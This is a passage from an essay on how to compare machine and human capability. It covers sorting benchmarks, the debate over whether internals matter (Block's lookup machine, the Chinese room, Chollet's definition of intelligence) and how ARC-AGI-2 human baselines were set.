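| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.992 | 0.904 | 0.869 | 0.830 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.989 | 0.709 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.823 | 0.694 | 0.679 | 0.562 |

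Most of the models put items in order almost perfectly but lost some items or added new ones, especially on long lists. On the harder tasks, DeepSeek-r1's order score rose with list length because it was returning some sorted list rather than sorting the items it had received.

The overall score is the average of the first two columns, multiplied by the third. A program can get a fairly high score without sorting anything. One that returned every list unchanged would get full marks for the items and about half marks for the order of a random list, which comes to about 0.75. One that always returned an empty list would also get 0.75, if we count an empty list as perfectly ordered. Both would rank above Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-r1. The score may still be useful for ranking the better models, but someone who needs a sorted list would want to know how often a model returns one with no mistakes.

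Some of the mistakes came from misunderstanding the task. Herbold included lists of number words to be sorted alphabetically, with "eight" before "one", but o3-mini often converted the words to figures and sorted them by value. DeepSeek-r1, which like o3-mini works through a problem in writing before answering, sometimes looked for an equation that would generate the list, or copied the list out repeatedly and lost items. Other mistakes were trivial. The two Claude models each left off the closing bracket about 200 times and lost a quarter of the marks for format, even when the list's contents were right.

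Differences between the models were not statistically significant on lists of up to eight items, and o3-mini was significantly better than GPT-4o only on lists of 256. If a model handles each item correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get a whole list of eight right 92 per cent of the time, but a list of 256 only 8 per cent. *SEPO* (2026), which presents a method for improving the instructions given to models, attributes a similar decline to errors compounding in this way. With its instructions, a small version of Llama 3.1 correctly sorted 79 per cent of lists of up to five words and 31 per cent of lists of 16 or more.

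The models in *SortBench* date from 2024 and early 2025. Far more capable ones have since replaced them, so the scores are no guide to the best models of 2026, but later tests on related tasks show some of the same kinds of error. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), a model putting US presidents in order added names that were not in the question in 85 per cent of trials with 40 presidents, but never in trials with ten or fewer. It may have been reproducing the full list from its training. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became unreliable at adding two numbers as the numbers got longer. Most of their mistakes came from misaligning the digits or carrying wrongly.

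Herbold says that people can sort reliably, though they find long lists tedious, but he did not test any people. His results rank the models against each other and do not show how they compare with a person given the same 256 random strings, a pencil and an hour. The models also had to sort without running code, a restriction that few users would impose. The task is much easier for a model that can write and run a one-line program, and in one test o3-mini's output noted that Python's own sorting function would be more convenient.

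### The sorting milestone in the 2016 survey

People may agree that a list is in order but disagree about whether a machine has passed a test of sorting. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year if it chose to. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore assessed 32 of these milestones and judged that ten had happened, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 15. He admitted that his judgements were somewhat subjective.

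The scorers shortened one milestone to "efficiently sort very large lists". The survey question was narrower than this shorthand, which describes something merge sort could do long before 2016. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts at first considered the milestone unmet because he read the question as requiring a certain type of neural network to do the sorting in a certain way. As evidence that it had been met, Levermore cited an algorithm that other researchers had tested on up to a billion numbers, where it was on average 3.38 times as fast as C++'s standard sorting routine. Stein-Perlman later deferred to him on this milestone, and pointed out that the algorithm was not a language model. He still felt strongly that language models should not count.

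The reason for excluding them is clearer in a companion milestone, which required a system to write good Python code for methods such as quicksort. In the question, the system was "given only" a specification of a sorted list and "several examples of lists undergoing sorting by quicksort". An ordinary language model has had much more than that, because it was trained on a great deal of public code, including many quicksort programs. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task, after training. He compared it with a milestone about playing the video game StarCraft "given a video of the screen", where he thought a system could train on other material as long as it played from the video.

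On Stein-Perlman's reading, a success would show that a machine had worked out a method from examples, while on Levermore's it would show only that the machine could produce the code. Similarly, some participants in Thompson's experiment discovered gnome sort and others copied it from a teacher. Both groups could make the same comparisons and earn the same scores, so a test of sorting alone would not distinguish them. A task meant to test discovery has to specify what each system may have learned beforehand.

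### What sorting has that other tasks lack

Sorting is unusually easy to test. Once the order is settled, everyone agrees on what a correct answer is. Answers are easy to check, since it takes only 999 comparisons to confirm that 1,000 numbers are in order, plus a count to confirm that they are the same numbers as in the original list. The possible inputs are easy to describe, so an examiner can draw lists from them at random. Many cognitive tasks lack at least one of these features.

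Even a task of putting things in order can have more than one correct answer. *StepBench* (2026) tested models on putting the steps of practical procedures into sequence. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, reproduced the reference order 87 per cent of the time when there were two steps and 33 per cent of the time when there were nine or more. But *StepBench* acknowledges that a different order may also be valid. For example, a cook can chop the carrots before the onions even if the recipe lists the onions first. The 33 per cent therefore measures how often the model matched one particular order, and may understate how often it produced a workable plan.

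Proving a theorem is close to sorting in most respects. The theorem and the rules of inference specify what counts as a proof, and if the proof is in a formal language, a program can check every step, however hard the proof was to find. The inputs are less clear, because there are infinitely many theorems, most of them of no interest to anyone, and mathematicians have no agreed way of drawing a fair sample. The choice of sample can affect whether people or programs do better. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, wrote that theorem-proving programs were usually far weaker than people but occasionally exceeded them in rarely visited areas of mathematics. A test made up of problems from those areas would have reversed the ranking.

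Translating a poem is much further from sorting. A translator may have to give up the rhyme to keep the meaning, or lose a pun to keep the metre. Good translators disagree about which to sacrifice, and no specification settles this for all of them. We could instead ask readers of both languages to choose between two versions without knowing who wrote them, and count how often they preferred each. This gives a definite result, but it measures only those readers' preferences, and other readers might choose differently.

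Smith objected to Turing's imitation game partly because it needs intelligent judges and partly because it cannot rank two intelligences. He wanted a test that could be run and judged mechanically. That standard works for formal proof but not for poetry, so insisting on it would leave out a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Human judges make the comparison less certain, but they can still decide which contestant did better.

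Giving advice lacks all three features. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. Good advice depends on what they want, which they may not know. The outcome may take years to appear, and even then nobody can see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The range of possible questions has no obvious limit, and a good adviser often has to work out that the person is asking the wrong one. We could assign many people at random to one adviser or another and compare their incomes or satisfaction five years later. This comparison would be well defined but slow and expensive, and someone who cared about neither income nor satisfaction would have no reason to accept it as a measure of good advice.

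Some advice is easier to assess than this. If the question is how to pay the least tax under the current rules, the answer is a number that an accountant can check. How closely a task resembles sorting depends on which version of it is tested, and examiners may be tempted to choose a version that is easy to mark. But a machine that gives better tax advice than a person doesn't necessarily give better career advice.

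### Whether a comparison needs a formula for the person

Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) argue in *Are people smarter than machines?* that philosophers should stop comparing machine intelligence with human intelligence. They distinguish emulating human abilities (matching or exceeding them) from simulating them (imitating them with some finite degree of success). They say that simulation can be tested but that emulation is not a well-defined aim, because nobody can state formally what human abilities are.

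One reason Maguire and colleagues give concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can calculate anything that a person can calculate by following fixed steps. Nobody has proved this thesis, and they think it is too informal to prove. Even if it is true, people may have abilities that do not consist in following steps. Turing wrote of mathematical intuition, meaning spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning. Maguire and colleagues argue that if we cannot represent such abilities, we cannot verify that a machine has matched them.

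This is a good objection to the claim that a machine can do everything a person can, but not to the claim that a machine scored higher than a person on a particular test, which requires only the two scores. More than half of the people who worked alone in Thompson's experiment used no method that the researchers could identify, and Haridi and colleagues could not say for certain how sorting time grows in people. Both teams still measured how well people did. If intuition helps people with a task, it will raise their scores, and researchers can record those scores without a formula for intuition.

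Maguire and colleagues also offer a proof that testing can never settle what a system does. Suppose an examiner tries a sealed box on a finite number of lists and concludes that it sorts. Another box could give the same answers on all of those lists but a wrong answer on one the examiner never tried. From the same tests, the examiner would wrongly conclude that the second box sorts.

The proof is correct, but it applies equally to a person in the box, so it gives no reason to treat machines differently. It also rules out only certainty, and Maguire and colleagues accept that a well-designed test can justify high confidence. For example, if the examiner draws lists at random and the box sorts 300 in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of lists from that range. That is usually enough for a comparison, which needs only an estimate of how often each system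 succeeds. We can also read the merge sort program and prove that it works on every list, but for people and large language models we have to rely on tests.

They do allow many comparisons with people. They agree that chess programs play better than any human, and cite one with a rating about 450 points above the best player's. They also think it makes sense to ask whether a machine translates better than the average bilingual person. They reject only the comparison with humanity as a whole. People keep building stronger chess programs, they argue, so humanity must know something about chess that no existing program does. Their main example is the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Within two years, its developers had built a version that beat the original by 100 games to 0.

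But being able to build a better player is different from being one. People can build a stronger crane than any that now exists, but that does not mean they can lift more than today's cranes. "Humanity" could mean all living players consulting each other over one game, without computers, or it could mean engineers with two years and a large budget. Both are well-defined opponents, and a program might beat the players but lose to whatever the engineers built.

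People also can't always improve on a program. Anyone can write a program that never loses at noughts and crosses, and nobody will ever build one that beats it. There is also a method that sorts lists of up to 11 items in the fewest comparisons any method can guarantee, so people can't improve on it by that measure. As Maguire and colleagues say, chess and Go may be too complicated for us to know when a program can't be improved, but the comparison is meaningful even if we can't find out the result.

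The argument is stronger for tasks in which people set the standard. Maguire and colleagues point out that humans as a group decide what counts as a correct translation, and conclude that whether machines translate better than humans is not a well-defined question. Suppose the best translation of a poem is defined as the one a panel of bilingual poets prefers. No machine could then judge translations better than the panel, because the panel could not be wrong. But a machine could still translate better than every poet on the panel, if the panel preferred the machine's versions to those its members had written.

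## Deciding whether it matters how the task is done

A panel of poets can choose the better of two translations without knowing how they were produced. If the poets later learned that a machine had copied the version they chose from a forgotten anthology, they would still prefer that version, but some would stop calling the machine a good translator. For those poets, being a good translator depends partly on the machine's internals, meaning the mechanism that produces its outputs. Anyone who defines intelligence as a capability has to decide whether intelligence also depends on internals.

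### The case for looking only at outputs

*On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, by Warisa Sritriratanarak and Paulo Garcia, argues that only outputs should count in judging whether something is intelligent. In black-box testing, a software engineer supplies inputs and checks the outputs without seeing how the program works. Engineers read the code mainly to find out why a program has failed. Sritriratanarak and Garcia want a definition of intelligence that a black-box test could apply, so that nobody could dismiss a machine by saying "that's not how humans think". They borrow a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in which a zoologist's account of swimming is of little use to someone studying submarines.

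There are good reasons to judge a system only by its outputs. A patient wants the right diagnosis, however the doctor reaches it, and we judge our colleagues' ability from their work without knowing how their brains produce it. If an internal difference between two systems matters to the work, it should change their outputs for some input. If no amount of testing would ever reveal such a change, it is hard to say what one system does better than the other.

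Sritriratanarak and Garcia also offer a formula. In simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

*I* = α*K* + β*P*/(γ*t*) + δ*K*′ + ε*P*′ − ζ*t*′

*K* is how closely the system's model of the world matches the real world, *P* is how close its chosen actions would bring the world to its goal, and *t* is the time it takes to choose them. *K* and *P* have a maximum of 1, for a perfect match. The marked letters are the changes in these quantities as the system gains experience. The last term has a minus sign so that a system that learns to choose faster scores higher. The Greek letters are weights.

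Because the formula divides by time, a system that picks a poor plan (*P* = 0.1) scores ten times as high on the second term as one that takes a hundred times as long to pick a perfect plan. No choice of weights can fix this. Elsewhere in the paper, Sritriratanarak and Garcia call for a weighted sum of accuracy and speed, which would avoid the problem.

A more serious problem is that the formula depends on more than the system's outputs. *K* describes a model inside the system, and *P* depends on what the actions achieve within that model, so a tester who sees only answers cannot determine either. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that they have not described how to measure the terms, and they suspect that an absolute test of intelligence is impossible. They could replace *K* with the system's answers to questions about the world, and *P* with what its actions achieve in the world, but the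 new definition would be close to Legg and Hutter's, which needs no internal model.

According to the outputs-only position, if two systems would give the same outputs on every input, in the same time and with the same resources, neither is more intelligent than the other.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine meant to refute this kind of definition. Suppose a test of conversation lasts an hour. Only a finite number of typed conversations can fit into that time. A huge team of programmers lists every one in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the questioner answers, the machine finds a listed conversation that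 begins with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine meets the definition of intelligence that Block is testing, which is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation.

Block thinks a being can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that at least one kind of mechanism rules out intelligence, whatever behaviour it produces.

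One of his supporting cases is weaker than it looks. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and seems to be a genius. In fact he is copying each grandmaster's moves on the other board, a method he got from a comic book. We can expose this without looking inside Jones, because a full comparison states what help each player may have. If the rules forbid him to use one grandmaster against the other, he will play no better than anyone else who read the same comic book.

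The conversation machine is harder to exclude, because it got its help before the test began. In a sense people do too, since a student brings to an exam what her teachers taught her. Block would say that teachers pass on general methods, while the programmers wrote the machine's actual replies. But people also rely on stored answers. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats a memorised value as a small lookup table, and most adults answer "seven times eight" this way. We would say that a person who knew only memorised products couldn't multiply, but we could tell that from her answers, by asking for 17 times 23. No question would expose a similar gap in Block's machine, at least in the first hour.

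### Sorting from a table

The same kind of machine can sort cards. Suppose it has to put ten shuffled cards, numbered 1 to 10, in order. It stores an entry for each of the 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the cards could arrive, and each entry lists the moves that sort them, such as "take the fourth card first, then the ninth". At ten bytes each, the entries take up about 36 megabytes, which fits on any phone. The machine reads the cards, finds the matching entry and carries out the moves without comparing one card with another.

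With 20 cards, the table needs about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> entries. At 20 bytes each, they would fill about 2.4 million disks of 20 terabytes. Another five cards would multiply the number of entries by more than six million. Merge sort, which takes less than a page of code, sorts 10, 20 or 25 cards equally well. The table for ten cards can't sort eleven, so the two machines are equal only if we limit the task to ten cards.

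If we limit the inputs, a lookup table can sort perfectly, and the fact that it only looks up answers is no reason to deny that it sorts. Block denied that his conversation machine, which also looks up its replies, is intelligent. Someone who agrees with him must think that intelligence, like pain and unlike sorting, depends on how the behavior is produced.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, contrasts having a cold with being fluent in Italian. Peter coughs and stays in bed, but he may be faking a cold to get out of school, because having a cold means having an infection as well as the symptoms. If Pietro chats for an hour in perfect Italian, though, it would be silly to say he is faking his fluency. Philosophers who reject Turing's test think intelligence is like a cold, while its defenders think it is like fluency.

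The word "intelligent" has more than one sense, and the two examples may fit different ones. Shieber says nobody can sensibly claim that a student who gets top marks in everything is faking intelligence, but adds that Turing's test is not about intelligence in that sense. Block also says that by "intelligent" he means something like having thought or reason at all, not what we mean when we call one person more intelligent than another. So his machine is a counterexample to defining *thinking* by outputs, but not to the claim that the machine converses better than Aunt Bertha's nephew, just as the table for ten cards is not a counterexample to defining sorting by results.

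### Whether the table is too big to matter

Nobody could build the table of conversations that Block's machine relies on. Block roughly estimates that a one-hour test would require 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber used this to argue for a limit on how long a conversation any such table could cover.

English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character that the questioner types roughly doubles the number of conversations to prepare for. A table for a conversation of *n* bits therefore needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries. Shieber used the age of the universe and the smallest volume that could hold a bit to estimate that the universe can store at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A table of that size could cover only about 670 bits of conversation, which is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.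 A much higher estimate would change little, since even a universe that could hold 10<sup>1000</sup> times as much would have room for a table covering only about 800 words.

A table as big as the universe would also be useless in conversation, because its signals would take billions of years to arrive. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this delay, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine a mile in radius that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

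Block had already answered this kind of objection by pointing out that he was attacking a definition, which has to fit every possible case. If someone defined a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus would refute the definition even if nobody had ever drawn one. Block also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that the machine's tapes could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber replies that current physics limits the information in any region, however finely its matter divides, but he accepts the point about definitions and thinks Block is right in principle.

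The obvious repair is to define a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block considered a version of this and called it a surrender, because a condition on how a machine stores or searches for its replies is a condition on its internals. That seems too quick when the aim is to compare two systems. Memory is one of the resources that any full comparison specifies, and we can limit it from outside by giving each system a fixed amount. The earlier comparison between merge sort and insertion sort, on a device with room for 1,500 numbers, limited how much the programs could store but not how they used that space.

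Block also imagines a computer that a limit on memory would not exclude. It predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Its computation need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks this machine is not intelligent either, though he seems less sure than he was about the table. The intuition is also much weaker here, since nobody wrote the replies in advance. According to Shieber, Block later said that a related claim in the same paper, about a robot that runs a description of a person's psychology, went too far.

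So if we share Block's verdict on his table, it refutes a definition of thinking by outputs, though Shieber's calculation shows that we will never encounter such a table. If a real machine talks sensibly for ten minutes about whatever we choose, it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block suggests, for example, a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's statements into questions. Such a hybrid might do as well as an average, rather bored person, but someone trying to expose it would probably succeed.

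The table is also a problem for people who say that no computer could converse like a person. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) supposes that two people would never exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one was convinced that the other was conscious. A table of every such exchange would be absurdly large but finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks that no real computer will pass has to argue either that every such program would need impossible resources or that nobody could find one that would not. Aaronson sees little hope of proving either claim at present.

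### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published a different thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply that the rules specify and passes it back. The rules are so good that the people outside think he is a native speaker. Searle argues that he would still understand no Chinese, and that since a computer running a program does what he does in the room, running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

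One common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, without the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Whether or not he is right, Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker and argues that it still doesn't understand Chinese. Aaronson therefore lists him among those who concede that a program might pass every test of intelligence but say that passing is not enough. Suppose the slips of paper held lists of Chinese words, and the rules told Searle how to put them in dictionary order by counting strokes. He could sort the lists without knowing what any of the words meant, and they would be just as useful to the people waiting outside.

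Critics have also objected that the story encourages us to picture something simple, like a clerk with a giant table, when no such table could fit in the universe. A compact program that answered as well would need to represent abstract ideas, learn and reason, so it would be less obvious that nothing in the room understands. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting because it implies that a small program would have a mind because it was small, while a huge table with exactly the same outputs would not have one. He is reluctant to say whether that is true.

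People sometimes start with a claim about capability and, when it fails, switch to a claim about understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that a system of formal rules is consistent, while a computer bound by those rules cannot. Aaronson points out that a programmer could easily make a computer print "I believe that these rules are consistent" and answer questions about why. Penrose's defenders may reply that this wouldn't count because the computer wouldn't really see that the rules are consistent. That may be so, but they are then no longer describing a test that people pass and computers fail.

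### Skill that training can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a given task, by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. This objection doesn't depend on whether the program understands the task. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a chess program. Chollet thinks the intelligence on display belongs to the researchers who wrote the program, much as Block credits his machine's puns to its programmers.

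Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from less experience and less built-in knowledge, over a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Suppose Amira and Ben both translate Portuguese contracts into English without mistakes, but Amira took two years to learn and Ben took ten. If they started with the same knowledge, Amira is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If Amira grew up speaking Spanish, we can't tell, because that head start might explain why she learned faster.

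Learning can be tested from outside, so Chollet's definition need not refer to internals, although it may seem to because two translators who now produce identical work get different scores. We could give Amira and Ben a month with a Finnish grammar, which is new to both, and see who translates better at the end. In the full form of a comparison, the task is "learn an unfamiliar task", the inputs are a range of such tasks, and the resources include how many examples or hours each learner may have. Chollet writes that skill at a task shows intelligence only if the task involves acquiring skills across a broad range of others. So he replaces one capability with another, and an outputs-only definition can include it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's formula already has three terms for improvement with experience.

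A system's outputs don't reveal what knowledge was built into it. A program could already contain merge sort but give bad answers until it had seen twenty examples, and then sort perfectly. Its record on that task would be the same as a real learner's. To tell them apart by testing, we would have to set many tasks that the programmer couldn't have foreseen, because the program would need a hidden routine for each one. Otherwise we have to ask what the system contained or had met before the test, as in the dispute about whether an AI that writes quicksort has worked it out from examples. Chollet's puzzle set, ARC, is meant to address this problem by relying only on knowledge close to what people are born with.

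Whether to measure skill or learning efficiency depends on what we want to know. A client who needs a Portuguese contract translated this afternoon has no reason to prefer Amira, but an agency that expects work in Finnish next year does. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when we only want the task done as specified. His definition also gives odd results if we apply it to everything people call intelligence. Some brain injuries leave a person unable to form lasting memories but still able to argue well and play good chess. She would score very badly at acquiring skills, yet few of her friends would say she had lost her intelligence.

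### Whether every sorter is slightly intelligent

An outputs-only definition may also seem too broad. If intelligence is success at tasks, every sorting program has a little of it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's definition seems to have a similar problem. They say intelligence combines learning, stored knowledge and reasoning, and that a system with at least one of these is at least partly intelligent. They conclude that language models are partly intelligent, which sounds sensible, but a printed telephone directory would seem to qualify too, because they define knowledge as information about the world.

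The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues would accept something like this. Usually one program moves all the numbers in a list, but in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* each number followed its own rule for when to change places. Some numbers were "damaged" and failed to carry out the rule. With these faults, the self-sorting lists were more reliable than the traditional versions. Sometimes a list became less orderly for a while as the numbers moved around a defect, and then became more orderly than before. When the numbers in one list followed two different methods, those with the same method tended to cluster, although the rules did not call for this. Levin and his colleagues see this behavior as a very basic form of intelligence that nobody had explicitly programmed.

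The reliability is a real difference in capability. Sorting with faulty parts is harder than sorting without them, just as the woman's task is harder if she has to sort her bookshelf again after somebody disturbs it. The temporary setbacks are less convincing as evidence of intelligence. If a person in a maze walks away from the exit to get round a wall, we suppose that she planned it, but none of the numbers has a plan, and a list can become less orderly just because simple rules have met an obstacle. The detour also doesn't affect the result if we score only the final list, so anyone who counts it as a sign of intelligence is considering how the list got sorted, which doesn't count on the outputs-only view.

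A definition that requires us to call a sorting program "intelligent" has changed the ordinary meaning of the word. But we can say that one system solves more problems than another without deciding how many a system must solve to count as intelligent, just as we can say that one child is taller than another without deciding whether either is tall. We can also keep the word for systems that succeed at a wide range of tasks, as Legg and Hutter do, and say only that the program is good at sorting.

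### What tests and code can show

A system's internals may be good evidence of its capability even if they play no part in the definition. Tests alone could never prove that the sealed box sorts every list, though random tests could justify high confidence that it does. The same reasoning applies to a system that makes some mistakes. If it can answer at most half of all possible questions, its chance of getting at least 75 out of 100 random ones right is at most about 1 in 500, according to a formula that Shieber uses. That chance shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows.

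The questions have to be random, or at least out of the system's control. If a developer asks only questions he knows his program handles well, the transcript will look as impressive as one from a fair test. Shieber concludes that a transcript is weak evidence for anyone except the person who chose the questions.

Reading a program's code can show that it sorts every possible input correctly, as it does for merge sort, but no single procedure can tell from the code whether any given program sorts. Given any program X and an input for it, we can write a new program that first runs X on that input, ignores the result, and then sorts whatever list it has received by merge sort. If X eventually stops, the new program sorts correctly; otherwise it never returns a list. A procedure that could tell whether any program sorts could therefore also tell whether X stops, and Turing's work in the 1930s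 implies that no procedure can do that for every program.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result from sorting to every property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's internals, such as whether it is longer than a million characters, which anyone can answer by counting. It can therefore be easier to see that a program consists of a large table than to find out whether all the entries are right.

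The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but we may still be able to prove what particular programs can do. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to a language model that reads and writes a limited amount of text, because such a system always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle we could test every input, but there are 10<sup>60</sup> ways to fill a list of 20 places from a stock of 1,000 names, so in practice we can test only a sample.

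Test results tell us more about a system when we know something about how it works. Suppose two sealed boxes have each correctly sorted 300 random shuffles of ten cards. From the results alone, we should expect the same of both. If we open them and find that one uses a lookup table of all 3,628,800 orderings and the other uses merge sort, we can predict that the first will fail with eleven cards and the second will not. We should also worry more about rare mistakes in the table, because the tests had only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of catching a single wrong entry, whereas a mistake in merge sort's few instructions would probably have caused errors in many of the tests. Someone who thinks only outputs matter to capability can therefore still have reason to look inside the boxes.

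### Consciousness and moral status

Sritriratanarak and Garcia extend their approach to feelings. They define a sensation by what it does, so a robot that recharges when its battery runs low behaves "exactly" as a hungry animal does. They call a system sentient if its model of the world includes itself, which makes a robot that tracks its own position slightly sentient. They can use the word that way, but most people who ask whether a robot is sentient want to know whether it feels anything, and a battery reading does not settle that. Their definition has the same problem as behaviourism, because a skilled actor can behave as if he is in pain when he isn't.

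The outputs-only view can be right about capability without being right about consciousness. To infer consciousness from capability, we need a theory of what consciousness depends on, and different theories lead to different conclusions about the same machine. A functionalist would say that a friend whose brain turned out to be a microchip had a mind all along, as long as the chip's states played the right roles. According to Aaronson, Searle has made it clear that he would conclude the friend had never been a person.

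The same goes for moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. Many people think moral status depends at least partly on whether the being can suffer. A newborn baby can do hardly any of the tasks in this comparison, but people don't take that as a reason to ignore its pain. Making a sorting program faster doesn't give it interests. Someone who thinks moral status depends on reasoning or on having plans for the future would give more weight to capability, but would still have to decide whether Block's machine reasons or only repeats what its programmers wrote.

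## Choosing the people to compare with

Whether a chess program plays better than a person depends on which person is meant. Any program that follows the rules plays better than a newborn baby, but saying that a program beats the world champion is a far bigger claim. In the full form of a comparison, the person is B. For B, researchers usually use a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the task.

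When someone says a machine is better than people at a task, we have to know which people they mean and what tools those people have, because the machine could beat some and lose to others. Most British adults can't translate a Portuguese contract into English at all, so a machine that gets one sentence in three right is better at it than they are. A professional translator would be much harder to beat, and the best translator alive harder still. An agency whose translators correct each other's drafts might do better than any of them alone. Any of these people might also have a dictionary, a search engine or the machine itself.

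### One set of puzzles, several human scores

ARC-AGI-2 is the 2025 successor to Chollet's puzzle set ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The foundation that runs the test published two human scores when it launched the new set, 60 per cent for the average tester and 100 per cent for "at least 2 humans" (ARC Prize, 2025). In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is well above the average tester's score but below the 100 per cent for "at least 2 humans".

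No single tester is known to have scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes testing candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation dropped any that fewer than two of them solved. Any set of puzzles chosen this way will have a pooled human score of 100 per cent, however hard the puzzles are. The foundation kept the two-person rule for the interactive sequel, ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*).

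A pool can also do far better than anyone in it. Suppose nine people each solve half of the puzzles, and chance decides which half. About 98 per cent of the puzzles will then have at least two solvers, although nobody scores much above 50 per cent. If all nine solve the same half, pooling adds nothing. Requiring only two solvers also lets in some puzzles that most people can't do. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of nine testers solve it is still about 26 per cent.

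For the pooled score, an examiner who already knows the answers counts a puzzle as solved if two people got it right, whereas a team of nine would have to decide for itself which answers to submit. The team would probably decide well on these puzzles, because anyone can check a suggested rule against the examples. But nine people advising someone on whether to leave a secure job have no such check, and they may vote down the best answer. A model's score would probably also go up if we pooled its answers in the same way, by giving it nine separate attempts and counting any puzzle it solved twice.

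### What the average tester scored

The average is less definite than the single figure of 60 per cent suggests. An anonymous-looking detail, such as whether to count puzzles that the foundation later dropped, changes it by several points:

| What is counted | Human score |
|---|---|
| All attempts during testing, including puzzles later dropped | 62% |
| All attempts, as reported after the puzzles were selected | 66% |
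| Attempts averaged puzzle by puzzle, after selection | 75% |
| Average tester in the launch announcement | 60% |
| Estimate for the 120 puzzles used to score the leading models | 53% or lower |

The last figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post that audits the baseline. A chart in the technical paper shows that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of those 120 puzzles solved it. The post attributes the much higher figure of 75 per cent to the large public training set, which contains easier puzzles.

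Claude Opus 5 is ahead of the average tester on every row of the table, by 15 to 37 points. The result for GPT-5.2, an earlier model, depends on which row is used. Its score of 52.9 per cent is about level with the average tester by the post's estimate, but seven points behind by the launch announcement's figure.

All of these averages may understate what the testers could do. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, on top of $115 to $150 for turning up. As the post points out, people paid this way earn the most by leaving hard puzzles quickly and looking for easy ones. Chollet and colleagues also counted any puzzle that a tester viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a tester who skipped a puzzle after six seconds had failed it. But the testers were volunteers, and people who volunteer to solve puzzles may be better at them than the general public.

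The post also considers whether the average is low because some puzzles have several equally good answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that certain puzzles are ambiguous, and allows two tries partly for this reason. If most puzzles were ambiguous, even a perfect solver would often miss the official answer. A model's score of 90 per cent makes this much less likely, and suggests that most of the testers' failures were on puzzles with an answer they could have found.

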